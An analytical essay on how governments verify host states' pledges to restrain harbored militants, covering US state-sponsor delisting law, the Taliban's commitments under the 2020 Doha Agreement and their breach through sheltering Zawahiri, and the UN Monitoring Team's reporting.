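# Host-State Pledges to Restrain Harbored Actors, and How Outsiders Verify Them

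## What host states promise, and what it means to check

Governments that shelter armed groups or wanted people have often promised other governments to restrain, expel or hand over those they shelter. They usually want something in return, such as relief from sanctions, the withdrawal of foreign troops or an end to attacks on their territory. The *host state* is the government, recognized or not, that controls the territory where the actor is sheltered. The *harbored actor* is whoever or whatever the host shelters or tolerates, such as a militia, a fugitive or, perhaps in the future, an AI system running on computers inside its borders. The *pledge* is the host's stated promise to do something about that actor. The government that receives the pledge must then judge whether the host has kept it, mostly from outside the territory, because its own people cannot freely enter.

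### Kinds of pledge

Some pledges are much easier for outsiders to check than others, largely because of how they are worded.

A promise to hand over a named person is the easiest kind to check. The receiving government ends up with him in custody, can confirm his identity from fingerprints, and needs no access to the host's territory. A breach is also easy to detect, because he doesn't arrive on the agreed day. The two governments can still dispute whether the host had him in the first place. In 2015, shortly before President Obama announced that he meant to take Cuba off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism (a list that brings restrictions on aid, arms and finance), a member of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution on the fugitives sheltering there. It called on the administration to keep pressing for the extradition of all of them, believed to number more than 70,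 according to *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The House took no further action on the resolution. If a demand of that kind names each fugitive, though, the receiving government can check whether the host has handed over each one.

Expulsion is harder to verify, because part of the proof lies in another country. If the actor flies to a state that openly admits him, that state can confirm his arrival, which makes the case much like a handover. If he crosses a land border at night, outsiders have little beyond the host's word. He can also come back, so a true report of his departure in March may be out of date by June.

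Outsiders can partly check a promise to close camps, because satellites can photograph a firing range and visitors can see whether anyone still sleeps in the barracks. But this confirms only that the host has closed the camps outsiders already knew about. The trainees may have moved to a walled compound in a town, which looks like any other compound from above. A promise to disband a group is similarly hard to verify, since fighters can hand over their rifles at a ceremony and still answer to the same commanders.

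When a host promises to stop supporting a group, there may be no site to photograph. Support means money, weapons, passports, warnings and safe passage. The evidence comes from intercepted calls, defectors, bank records and the serial numbers on captured weapons. Intelligence agencies keep most of it secret, so other governments have to trust the government that holds it.

The hardest promise to check is one to prevent any use of the territory against other countries, as the Taliban promised in the 2020 Doha Agreement with the United States. It covers every district and even groups that the host has never heard of, with no end date. Outsiders can show a breach by finding one attack planned on the host's soil, but they cannot confirm compliance however long they search. The definition of a terrorist sanctuary in the US law on annual terrorism reports gives some idea of how broad such a promise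 is. According to the Congressional Research Service, the definition includes areas that terrorists use for training, fundraising or recruitment, or merely pass through, and it counts a country's waters and airspace as part of its territory.

Both sides probably favor broad wording when they sign. The government that asks for the pledge can tell its public that the pledge covers everything, and the host takes on a duty whose breach others will struggle to prove.

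### Monitoring, verification and the decision

*Monitoring* is gathering evidence on whether the host is keeping its pledge. *Verification* is judging from that evidence whether the host has kept it. A political decision follows, such as whether to lift sanctions, withdraw troops or bomb. Different people often handle these steps. The UN's Monitoring Team, a group of experts that reports to the Security Council's sanctions committees on the Taliban and on Al-Qaida and Islamic State, collects evidence and offers assessments but cannot lift sanctions. In the United States, intelligence agencies collect the evidence, the President certifies to Congress, and the Secretary of State removes the country from the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

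Decisions about the US list of state sponsors of terrorism can depart from the evidence of what a host has done. The Congressional Research Service reports that President George W. Bush took North Korea off the list in 2008 as part of negotiations over its nuclear weapons program, and that the Trump administration put it back in 2017. In January 2025, President Trump returned Cuba to the list one week after the Biden administration had removed it, according to The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries*. Any support Cuba gave terrorists could hardly have changed much in a week. A removal that needs 45 days' notice to Congress also could not have taken effect in that time, which may be why other accounts date Cuba's present listing from 2021. The lifting or return of sanctions is therefore weak evidence of whether a host has kept a pledge.

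### Hosts that will not and hosts that cannot

Suppose a camp is still open a year after the host promised to close it. The host may be unwilling to close it, because the group is useful to the government or popular with the government's supporters. Or the host may lack the soldiers to do it. Unwillingness and weakness look much alike from outside, and an unwilling government has good reason to claim it is too weak to act.

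Sanctions may persuade an unwilling government to comply, but they deprive a weak one of the money and equipment it would need to do so. An unwilling host also obstructs inspectors by warning the group, choosing which sites they see and delaying their visas. A weak host may still have the actor on its territory, but it has less reason to hide it and may even want outsiders to see how bad things are. Willingness to let inspectors in is therefore one of the better signs of good faith, though a government may also refuse them out of pride or to protect military secrets unrelated to the pledge.

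Another sign of whether a government is sheltering a group is whom the group attacks. Islamic State and other extremist groups have attacked the Syrian transitional government's forces, minorities, and US personnel since 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). If a group is killing a government's soldiers, that government is probably not sheltering it, although a government can fight one faction and protect another.

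The American definition of sanctuary depends mainly on whether a government is willing to let terrorists use its territory. It applies where a government expressly consents to that use or "with knowledge, allows, tolerates, or disregards" it. A government that does not know about the use falls outside the definition. It is unclear whether the definition covers a government that knows but is too weak to act, because "tolerates" might not describe that government and Congress included no test of capacity.

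### Why absence is hard to prove

A kept promise to hand someone over ends with a person in a cell. Most other pledges, if the host keeps them, end with nothing to see, and outsiders have to reason from a search that came up empty. The worth of that search depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the actor has gone. Let *d* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the search would find the actor if it were still there. If the actor has gone, the search finds nothing (assuming that the searchers raise no false alarms). If the actor is still there, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − *d*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the actor has gone, given that the search found nothing, is

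*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

An observer who thinks the chances are even starts with *p* = 0.5. A short visit to a few sites that the host picked might have *d* = 0.3, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59, barely better than the observer's initial guess. A search with *d* = 0.9 gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. The inspectors report finding nothing in both cases, so their report is worth little to anyone who does not know how thorough the search was.

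The starting guess also matters, so two governments can read the same inspection report and disagree in good faith. An observer who has seen the host lie before and starts at *p* = 0.2 reaches only 0.71 after the thorough search and 0.26 after the weak one.

Repeated searches help if each has an independent chance of success. If an actor is present, seven independent searches with *d* = 0.3 will all miss the actor about 8 percent of the time, slightly better than the 10 percent for one search with *d* = 0.9. In practice, searches are seldom independent. If all seven teams work from the same list of sites and the actor is somewhere else, the later visits add nothing.

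Nobody can measure *d*, the chance of detecting a violation, for a mountain province, so analysts have to guess at it. If the same agencies, using the same methods, once overlooked a large camp for years, then *d* was low, and nobody should be reassured when they report nothing now. Host officials can also bring *d* close to zero by tipping off the group before each visit. If *d* is zero, finding nothing gives the observer no reason to revise the original guess about whether the host is keeping its pledge.

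### Leaving the US list of state sponsors

Congress has written into law what a government must show before it can leave the U.S. list of state sponsors of terrorism and end the penalties. The Secretary of State adds a country to the list after determining that its government has repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism. Three statutes then penalize the country: the Foreign Assistance Act cuts off most aid, the Arms Export Control Act stops arms exports and related credit, and the Export Controls Act of 2018 restricts trade in sensitive goods. The United States must also oppose World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans to the country.

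Sheltering people can count as support. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo relisted Cuba in January 2021, he accused it of "granting safe harbor to terrorists", as JURIST's *US State Department returns Cuba to list of state sponsors of terrorism* (2021) reported. But the statutes' treatment of harboring has changed. Until 1989 the aid law explicitly penalized countries that granted sanctuary to terrorists. In 1985 Congress required the President, before lifting the export restrictions, to certify that the country had given no support *or sanctuary* to any major terrorist or group for six months. In 2004 it added sanctuary to the export law's definition of repeated support, and in 2018 it repealed that law. The current certification refers only to support, which leaves the executive branch some room to decide whether merely tolerating a group counts.

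All three statutes provide the same two ways to remove a government from the list. The text for foreign aid is in section 2371 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Under the six-month route, the President must send Congress a report at least 45 days before the removal takes effect. The report must justify the removal and certify that the government has not supported international terrorism during the preceding six months and has given assurances that it will not do so in the future. Under the change-of-government route, the President must also report before the removal takes effect, but there is no 45-day wait or required six-month record. That report must certify that there has been "a fundamental change in the leadership and policies" of the government, that it is not supporting terrorism now, and that it has given the same assurances.

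The six-month certificate provides weak verification. The President certifies that something did not happen, but the statutes set no standard for how thoroughly anyone must have looked. They do not name an inspector or require the host to admit one. The assurances concern the future, so nobody can verify them on the day the President signs. The Congressional Research Service points out that the President does not have to tell Congress when the six months begin. Legislators may therefore first hear of the trial period when it is over.

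The length of the period matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that continuing support has a 10 percent chance of coming to light in any given month. Over six months, *d* is then about 0.47, and an observer who started at even odds ends at 0.65. Over 24 months, *d* rises to 0.92 and the observer ends at 0.93. A longer period would help only if someone was watching during it. A 2017 House bill, summarized in LegiScan's *State Sponsors of Terrorism Review Enhancement Act* (2017), would have lengthened the period from six months to 24 and doubled the notice to Congress to 90 days. It did not get past the Foreign Affairs Committee.

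Congress has limited power to block a removal. Only the Arms Export Control Act provides a procedure for doing so, and it covers only the six-month route. Both chambers must pass a joint resolution within the 45 days, and the President can veto it. Congress has never blocked a removal this way, though before this year presidents and secretaries of state had taken six governments off the list: Iraq, South Yemen, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Sudan. Iraq, North Korea and Cuba were later relisted. The President can also waive some restrictions while a country is still listed, so a host may get part of its reward before anyone has certified anything.

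Syria is the latest country to leave the list. The fall of its ruler, Bashar al-Assad, in 2024 would seem to suit the change-of-government route, but the Trump administration used the six-month one. The printed certification, the House of Representatives' *Certification of Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026), is dated 9 July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the removal 46 days later, on 24 August, in a press statement, *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (Rubio, 2026). Even the 45-day check was in some doubt, because Syria's designation rested on the Export Controls Act and the Congressional Research Service had asked whether the blocking procedure applied to it. Iran, North Korea and Cuba remain on the list (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*). The Center Square,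 a US news service, dates their present listings to 1984, 2017 and 2021 respectively.

The Security Council imposes and ends sanctions by resolution, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. No general rule requires a six-month record or a certificate. The Council can write its own conditions into a resolution, and its members then vote as they like on whether the host has met them. One permanent member can therefore keep sanctions in place after the other fourteen members are satisfied, unless the sanctions have an expiry date, in which case one veto can stop their renewal. By contrast, a US President who is satisfied, or who wants something else from the host, only has to certify and wait out the notice period. A host under both kinds of sanctions has to satisfy both the President and the Council, which may want different things from it.

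## The Taliban's promises in the 2020 Doha Agreement, and their breach

The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 because the Taliban, who then ruled most of the country, were sheltering al-Qaida, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. On 29 February 2020, an American envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, and the Taliban's deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw its troops, and the Taliban promised not to let anyone use Afghan soil to threaten the United States or its allies.

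The Afghan government took no part in the talks, although it held Kabul and the other cities. The Taliban were therefore a host state in only part of the country, mostly the countryside, when they made their pledge. Their duties under the agreement apply "in areas under their control" until negotiations among Afghans produce a new government. Those negotiations failed and the Taliban took Kabul by force in August 2021, so on a plain reading the pledge now covers all of Afghanistan.

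### Five commitments

The published text is four pages long. The United States sent it to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020). Part Two lists the Taliban's five numbered commitments.

The broadest of the Taliban's five promises is not to allow anyone, including al-Qaida, to use Afghan soil to threaten the security of the United States and its allies. Its breadth makes it the hardest of the five to verify. It also restricts what people do in Afghanistan but leaves open whether they may live there, so an al-Qaida veteran who lives in Kandahar and threatens nobody does not obviously put the Taliban in breach.

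The Taliban also agreed to "send a clear message" that people who threaten the United States and its allies have no place in Afghanistan, and to instruct their own members not to cooperate with such people. The Taliban do not have to publish the message or the instruction, so outsiders cannot easily check either one. Ruttig (2021) points out in *A Deal in the Mist*, a report for the research group Afghanistan Analysts Network, that the agreement never explains what counts as a clear message. He found no public sign of the message or the instruction for most of the first year.

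The most demanding commitment is to stop such groups from recruiting, training and raising money, and not to host them. The words "will not host them" would come close to a duty to expel if they weren't qualified by "in accordance with the commitments in this agreement". Those commitments are mostly about threats, and one of them lets some foreigners stay.

The asylum pledge commits the Taliban to handle people seeking asylum or residence under international migration law and the agreement, so that they "do not pose a threat". Ruttig reads this as a clause that might allow foreign fighters to stay if they give up fighting, which fits badly with the message that they have no place in the country. Only the Taliban could have run a procedure to decide who had really given up, and Ruttig thought outsiders would struggle to monitor it.

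Lastly, the Taliban promised not to issue visas, passports or other papers that would let dangerous people enter Afghanistan. This is the narrowest promise and perhaps the easiest to check, since travel documents leave traces and are sometimes found on captured men. In 2020, though, no other government would have accepted Taliban papers. The clause also does not cover al-Qaida members who were already in the country or who walked in over the mountains.

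### What the text leaves out

No clause obliges the Taliban to expel or hand over anyone, or to renounce al-Qaida. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and the Taliban sign accord to end war in Afghanistan* (2020) reported that critics attacked the lack of a renunciation on the day of the signing. American officials nevertheless described the deal as if it required one. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo spoke beforehand of the Taliban's promises of "severing ties with terrorists", a phrase that HSToday set beside the weaker wording on recruiting, training and hosting. After the signing, he told Fox News that the Taliban had committed to breaking with al-Qaida. Officials of both parties later faulted the Taliban for failing to cut these ties. The evidence that the ties survived is strong, but cutting them is a stricter standard than anything in the published text.

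The agreement also names no inspectors and sets no test for deciding whether one side has broken it. Its opening lines mention "guarantees and enforcement mechanisms", but *United States Signs Agreement with the Taliban* (2020), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, found no concrete enforcement provisions for either side. It also noted signs that the parties may not have meant the text to be legally binding, such as the repeated use of "will" where a treaty would normally use "shall".

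All five commitments protect only "the United States and its allies", and the agreement does not list the allies. The Taliban plainly did not count the Afghan government among them, because within days their spokesman announced that attacks on its forces would continue. The prisoner clause has the same gap. The Taliban promised that their freed prisoners would not threaten the United States and its allies, so a freed prisoner who resumed fighting the Afghan army did not violate the published text. Neighboring countries had to argue about whether the pledge covered them, as Pakistan later did over the TTP.

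### What the United States gave, and when

The American promises had numbers and dates. The table sets them against Ruttig's account of where things stood a year after the signing.

| American promise | Date in the agreement | Position in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut US troops to 8,600 and leave five bases | Within 135 days (mid-July 2020) | Kept, with at least ten bases closed |
| Withdraw all remaining US and allied forces | Within 14 months (end of April 2021) | On schedule |
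| Work for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners | 10 March 2020 | Kept, over five months late |
| Get Taliban members off the UN sanctions list | Aim of 29 May 2020 | No removals |
| Lift US sanctions on Taliban members | Goal of 27 August 2020 | No visible progress |

The agreement set out a troop withdrawal in two stages. The United States promised the first, a cut to 8,600 troops, unconditionally. It promised to withdraw the rest "with the commitment and action on the obligations" of the Taliban, which seems to mean that it could stop if the Taliban did not meet those obligations. The agreement includes no procedure for deciding whether the Taliban had met them.

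The Afghan government held the prisoners, so the United States could not release them itself. Washington pressed the government to free them while the Taliban were still refusing to meet Afghan negotiators. The Afghan government later said it had recaptured 600 of them fighting alongside the Taliban. The Taliban said about 40 were back in custody, most of them seized in raids on their homes.

Both sanctions promises, however, were to take effect only once talks among Afghans began, which happened in September 2020, after both target dates had passed. The United States therefore gave up early what it could hardly take back, but could still withhold sanctions relief.

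Ruttig found the same imbalance in how compliance could be verified. Anyone could monitor the withdrawal by counting troops and bases, but there was no known mechanism for monitoring whether the Taliban met their obligations on al-Qaida.

### The classified annexes

The agreement may have contained more in its two classified annexes, which members of Congress read in a secure room under the Capitol in the week after the signing. According to the New York Times' *A Secret Accord With the Taliban* (2020), the annexes were at most a few pages long, often with a sentence or two on each point. They set out a timeline, the kinds of attack each side would forgo, and how the Americans would tell the Taliban where US troops were. Much of the text concerned a committee, its membership undisclosed, through which the two sides would discuss whether each was keeping its commitments.

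The Taliban had read the annexes, but the American public could not. A Pentagon spokesman told Task & Purpose, for its article *The Taliban is allowed to read classified documents*, that troop movements might interest Islamic State and al-Qaida. That is a fair reason to keep a convoy's route secret, but it does not explain why the test for Taliban compliance, if there was one, also had to be secret.

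Before the signing, a senior State Department official said that the United States would have "monitoring and verification", Good Morning America reported. Representative Liz Cheney, then the third-ranking Republican in the House, said that Pompeo had claimed there were "complex, interlocking verification mechanisms" (Washington Free Beacon, *Secret Deals With Taliban Don't Adequately Address Ties to Al Qaeda*). After reading the documents, she told a House hearing on 3 March that they contained neither verification measures nor a Taliban renunciation of al-Qaida. Three days later the State Department told the New York Times that the United States had "a robust monitoring and verification mechanism".

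Other readers of the annexes agreed with Cheney, including Democrats who opposed her on most other issues. Senator Chris Murphy called the thresholds "remarkably fuzzy". Representative Andy Kim, who had worked in Afghanistan as a civilian adviser, saw nothing that went "beyond trusting the word of the Taliban".

The two accounts may both be true. The State Department claimed that the United States had a mechanism, and Pompeo told Fox News that "we'll have the ability to see what they're doing", as Good Morning America quoted him. Both may have meant ordinary spying by American intelligence agencies, with no agreed right to inspect anything, whereas Cheney was talking about what the Taliban had accepted on paper.

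The two sides also had a military channel, which a Taliban negotiator said they used daily. When a rocket landed on an American base, officers could use the channel to complain and try to prevent another attack. But the Taliban never admitted to any of those attacks, so the Americans were unlikely to learn through it about, for example, an al-Qaida trainer in Helmand.

Spying of this kind also depended partly on the presence that the United States had agreed to end, because American troops, Afghan partners and bases all helped to gather intelligence. As these were lost, the chance of detection must have fallen, while the Taliban gained territory. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, told senators in September 2021 that guarding against attacks from Afghanistan would now be "much harder".

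### Withdrawal without a verdict

American officials initially said that breaches would have consequences. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in February 2020 that the United States "would not hesitate to nullify the agreement", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. In late March, with Taliban attacks on Afghan forces rising, Pompeo said that the Taliban had "largely" kept their side. In July, when the first stage of the withdrawal was nearly over, the regional commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, declined to say that the Taliban had yet kept their commitments.

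According to Milley's testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), Esper recommended on 9 November 2020 keeping between 2,500 and 4,500 troops in Afghanistan until conditions allowed further cuts. Two days later, Milley received an order to withdraw all troops by 15 January. After discussions about the risks, the administration rescinded that order, and on 17 November it ordered a cut to 2,500 instead. As Milley described them, neither order made the number of troops depend on a finding about al-Qaida.

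President Joe Biden's administration reviewed the agreement early in 2021. Khalilzad, who stayed on as envoy, later described three options to the House Foreign Affairs Committee: leave without insisting on the conditions, abandon the agreement, or make the withdrawal depend on Taliban compliance. He favored the last and thought that Secretary of State Antony Blinken did too. On 14 April 2021 Biden announced that all troops would leave. According to the committee's *Zalmay Khalilzad Transcribed Interview* (2024), a summary issued under its Republican majority, Khalilzad also said that nobody in 2021 had assessed whether the Taliban were keeping the agreement as a whole. He recalled that intelligence reports rated their conduct on terrorism "mixed to positive, not completely satisfactory".

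The generals judged the Taliban more harshly. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Gen. Austin Miller Transcribed Interview* (2024), General Austin Miller, the last US commander of the war, testified that the Taliban were not living up to their commitment to cut ties with terrorist groups. Milley told the senators that the Taliban had met one condition out of seven, which was not to attack US forces. Part Two has only five commitments, and none explicitly requires a ceasefire with American troops. Milley was probably also counting promises in the annexes, but he did not list the seven. Even the condition he said the Taliban had met had exceptions, since Miller recalled at least a couple of rocket or mortar attacks on US forces.

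Khalilzad, the intelligence agencies and the generals used at least two different standards and reached different verdicts. This was almost inevitable because the agreement had no test for breach. Khalilzad himself judged that "we did not hold them to the conditions at the end".

### The house in Kabul

The clearest evidence of a breach came on 31 July 2022, eleven months after the last American troops left, when a US drone strike killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's leader since 2011, on a balcony in central Kabul.

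The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022) is the main source on how the United States found him. American agencies had known for years about a network that supported him, and after the withdrawal they watched for signs of al-Qaida in Afghanistan. In 2022 they found that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved into a house in Kabul. The family took precautions to avoid being followed to him. Over several months the agencies became confident that he was there too. As far as they knew, he never left the house after he arrived, but he spent long periods on the balcony.

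Before the strike, the agencies had to establish that the man was Zawahiri. A separate team of analysts reviewed the data on everyone living in the house and tried to rule out each reasonable alternative. They also studied how the house was built, to judge whether a missile could kill him without bringing it down on his family. Lawyers had to confirm that he was a lawful target. White House officials first heard the intelligence in early April, and Biden approved the strike on 25 July.

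Zawahiri's presence in Kabul was evidence of a breach only if the Taliban knew about it, since a fugitive can hide in a city without its government's knowledge. The same White House official said that senior figures in the Haqqani network, a powerful faction of the Taliban, knew he was there. An intelligence official told the Associated Press that the house belonged to a top aide of Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's acting interior minister, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Al Qaeda Emir Ayman al-Zawahiri killed in an US drone “tailored airstrike*. After the strike, the White House official said, Haqqani members closed off the area for hours and moved Zawahiri's family elsewhere.

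It is hard to believe that the Taliban were too weak to act here, as a host might claim about a remote valley, because an aide to the minister in charge of the police owned the house. The White House did not claim that the Taliban's supreme leader in Kandahar knew. The public has to take most of this on trust, because the official spoke anonymously and would not describe the intelligence.

There is some doubt about how far away the American observers were. The White House official said that there were "zero American personnel on the ground in Kabul" and that the operation proved the United States could find terrorists without troops in the country. But a senior intelligence official said that an American ground team had been in Afghanistan to support the strike, according to PBS NewsHour's *CIA drone strike kills al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri in Afghanistan*. Both statements could be accurate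 if the team was outside Kabul. But if the team was in Afghanistan at all, the case is weaker evidence for monitoring from a distance than the White House suggested.

Finding Zawahiri does not mean that the agencies would have found less prominent men. He was perhaps the most wanted person in the world, and they traced him through a family they already knew to look for. A bomb instructor with no such family and no reward offered for him would attract only a small part of that effort, and the chance of detecting him might be close to zero.

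### Accusations and consequences

Under the published text, the case against the Taliban is strong. Zawahiri was still making videos in the house, according to the White House official, and his videos that year urged attacks on the United States. That would breach both the promise not to let al-Qaida use Afghan soil to threaten Americans and the promise not to host such people. Khalilzad, who had good reason to defend his agreement, called it "a violation, full and complete". John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told reporters that the administration knew, and did not merely believe, that the Taliban had violated the agreement.

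The Taliban accused the Americans in turn. Reuters' *Taliban violated Doha agreement by sheltering Zawahiri* (2022) reported that their spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, called the strike a violation of "international principles". The Taliban could also cite the Doha text, in which the United States promised to refrain from using force against Afghanistan's "territorial integrity or political independence". The White House official had already described such action as "pursuant to the terms of the agreement", but no clause in the published text permits an air strike. Lawyers could argue about whether killing one man on a balcony violates a country's territorial integrity. There was no tribunal or joint commission to rule on either side's accusation.

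The consequences for the Taliban were small. The United States had already withdrawn its troops, so it could no longer respond by delaying their departure. It had also already frozen billions of dollars belonging to Afghanistan's central bank, and the Taliban were still under sanctions. Two days after the announcement, Good Morning America (2022) reported that questions remained about how the United States would respond, and that the two sides were in direct contact. The Taliban also had some leverage, because they could affect the release of Mark Frerichs, an American captive, and the departure of Afghans who had worked for the United States. Biden had asked about both before he approved the strike.

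Just Security (2025) reported that a Taliban spokesman had said the group was "no longer moving forward based on" the Doha Agreement. The article urged the United States to repudiate the agreement too.

### The case for partial compliance

Defenders of the Taliban, and some defenders of the agreement, can argue that it achieved its main purpose. Al-Qaida is not known to have attacked the United States from Afghanistan since the signing. Ruttig noted that the United States did not dispute this when the Taliban claimed it in February 2021. By that month, no American had died in combat in Afghanistan for a full year. The Taliban have also fought Islamic State's Afghan branch, which killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport in August 2021.

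If the pledge was meant to stop attacks on Americans, a host that keeps al-Qaida members quiet in Kabul may do more good than one that drives them out to places where nobody watches them. The asylum clause gives some support to this reading of the pledge.

However, the Taliban's fight against Islamic State is weak evidence that they will restrain al-Qaida. Islamic State wants to overthrow the Taliban, so they would fight it even if they had promised Washington nothing. Al-Qaida's leaders are old allies who threaten other people, and the Taliban serve their own interests by protecting them. Only the Taliban's treatment of al-Qaida tests the pledge, because restraining al-Qaida would go against those interests.

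The lack of attacks is only slightly better evidence, because large attacks abroad are rare even when a group has a safe place to plan them. Suppose, for illustration, that an al-Qaida free to plot in Afghanistan would have a 10 percent chance each year of carrying out an attack that outsiders could trace there. There would still be a 66 percent chance of four years without such an attack. An observer who initially saw even odds that the Taliban were restraining al-Qaida would, after those four years, raise that estimate only to about 60 percent. The group may also have been too weak to attack, or may have preferred to rebuild first.

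Khalilzad went further and claimed, citing American intelligence, that al-Qaida's South Asian branch had been dismantled since the Taliban takeover. The Long War Journal's *Architect of Doha agreement wrongly claims* (2024) rejects this, and the committee that interviewed him said it had shown him evidence to the contrary. UN experts have also continued to report al-Qaida members in Afghanistan. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the intelligence Khalilzad cited.

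It may be fairest to say that the Taliban kept the promise that mattered most to Washington in 2020 and 2021, to leave departing troops mostly alone, but broke the promise on hosting. Whether that amounts to compliance depends on how much each commitment counts, and the agreement does not rank them.

### Whether better verification would have mattered

Ruttig and Cheney both rightly treated the lack of a monitoring mechanism as a serious flaw. But better evidence changes a decision only if the decision-makers would act differently on learning of a breach. Suppose a government weighs only the burden of staying against the harm it expects from leaving the country to a host in breach, and discounts that harm by the chance that there is no breach. Inspectors can remove the discount by proving a breach, but if the full harm is still smaller than the burden of staying, the government will leave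 anyway.

That seems close to how both administrations saw it. Khalilzad told the committee that President Trump was "very determined" to withdraw with or without an agreement, according to NDTV (2024). Khalilzad believed the administration's public statements had led the Taliban to expect it to leave whatever happened in the talks. For Biden, staying had become riskier because the Taliban's restraint toward American troops was tied to the departure date. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told the senators the intelligence was clear that the Taliban would attack U.S. forces again if the United States did not leave in accordance with the agreement. Austin also argued that the United States could strike terrorists from outside the country, which made the harm from leaving look smaller.

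Both presidents were also warned. McKenzie, Miller and Milley all thought that the Taliban were failing to meet important conditions, and Khalilzad agreed with a US inspector general's finding in January 2021 that they had not met the agreement's requirements. An inspection team would have added detail to what US commanders were already telling Washington.

A formal finding of breach, published and shared with allies, might still have affected the withdrawal. The timetable at least could be changed, since the order of 11 November 2020 to leave within about nine weeks was dropped after a discussion of the risks. A published finding would have been harder for a president to ignore than a general's private doubts. It might also have helped the Afghan government, because the United States had signed a separate declaration with Kabul that tied the final withdrawal to a "joint assessment", and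 the two governments had no agreed evidence on which to base one.

The Taliban probably would not have accepted inspectors, though. Kim thought they would agree to nothing more than the thin annexes. Even Murphy, who disliked the terms, was not sure that anyone could have written precise ones about keeping al-Qaida out. Taliban leaders who expected the Americans to leave regardless had little reason to grant a right of inspection in exchange for their departure.

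The United States might have achieved more by changing the order of its concessions than by improving its monitoring. If it had linked each troop cut to a specific step, such as a published order against hosting al-Qaida, the Taliban would have had something to lose at every stage. Instead, the Taliban received the prisoners and most of the withdrawal while the two sides were still arguing about what had been promised. Miller confirmed that after the April 2021 announcement the Taliban no longer had an incentive to negotiate with the Afghan government, and the same reasoning applies to their promises about al-Qaida.

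Sanctions were the exception because the United States had not lifted them by the target dates. They were still in place when it found Zawahiri, so evidence about who was living in Kabul could affect what the Taliban received.

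## The UN Monitoring Team and the Taliban's denials

For governments with no spies in Afghanistan, the UN Monitoring Team's reports are probably the main regular source on who lives there under Taliban protection. According to the UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), the Taliban deny that al-Qaida has any fighters in the country, current or former, and maintain that they comply fully with the Doha Agreement. They maintain this even though an American drone killed al-Qaida's leader in Kabul in 2022.

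### How the Team works

The Team reports to the Security Council's Taliban committee once a year and to its committee on al-Qaida and Islamic State every six months, and both series of reports cover al-Qaida in Afghanistan. In February 2026 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2816, which renewed the Team's Taliban mandate for 12 months, until 17 February 2027 according to Express News' *اقوام متحدہ کا بڑا فیصلہ*. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026) lists the Team's tasks, which include gathering information on sanctions breaches, reporting them to the Taliban committee and recommending a response. None of this gives the Team a right to enter Afghanistan without the Taliban's permission or to search houses there.

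Most of what the Team knows comes from governments. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (February 2026) states that the Team relied on the contributions and assessments of member states. The Team seldom names the state behind a claim. For the December 2025 report, it sent written questions to more than 50 states and international organizations, and fewer replied than in earlier years.

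The UN was also short of cash in 2025, which "severely constrained" the Team's travel. The Team relied instead on regional meetings, video calls and talks with delegations in New York. These are poor substitutes, because a diplomat in New York can pass on only what their government has cleared, and the Team cannot question the officer who handled the original source.

The Team made one visit to Afghanistan in the nearly 18 months that the December 2025 report covers. It requested the visit in August 2025. The visit was postponed once, and then, at the last moment, the Taliban's foreign ministry doubted that it could process the visas in time. Only two members reached Kabul, in November, where they met a range of people and attended a Taliban-hosted round table. The Team called the visit short and limited, and it stopped collecting information for the report on 9 November, so the trip can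 hardly have added much. The visa trouble may have been ordinary bureaucracy, though an unwilling host would behave the same way.

The UN Monitoring Team is better understood as a compiler of other governments' intelligence than as an inspection body. Two people attending a round table were unlikely to come across an al-Qaida commander.

### Four reports in twelve months

In December 2025 the Team called the Taliban's denial that any terrorist group operated in or from Afghanistan "not credible". It wrote that a wide range of states consistently reported the presence of al-Qaida, Islamic State's Afghan branch, several Central Asian groups and Tehrik-e Taliban Pakistan (TTP), which fights the Pakistani state partly from Afghan territory.

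The Team reported that the Taliban hosted and supported al-Qaida but also kept tight control of it. Senior commanders reportedly lived in Kabul. Al-Qaida in the Indian Subcontinent, the group's South Asian branch, was active in the southeast, where the Haqqani network is strong, and member states estimated that it had 200 to 300 members. Some states also reported that al-Qaida emissaries might be helping the Taliban mass-produce drones at former military bases in Kabul and in Logar province. The Team gave no number for al-Qaida proper and wrote only that the group's strength and location had not changed since the Team's earlier reports.

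The Team's findings on opium suggest that the Taliban could remove these people if they wanted to. Their leader banned poppy growing, and in 2025 cultivation was still more than 95 percent below its 2022 level. A government that can stop farmers across the country from planting a valuable crop can probably find some foreigners in its own capital. The Team added that the leader's orders are followed less closely in some places than in others, and that the Haqqanis can do much as they like provided they do not threaten the Taliban's unity. But the Taliban's tight control of al-Qaida suggests that they are strong enough to act against it.

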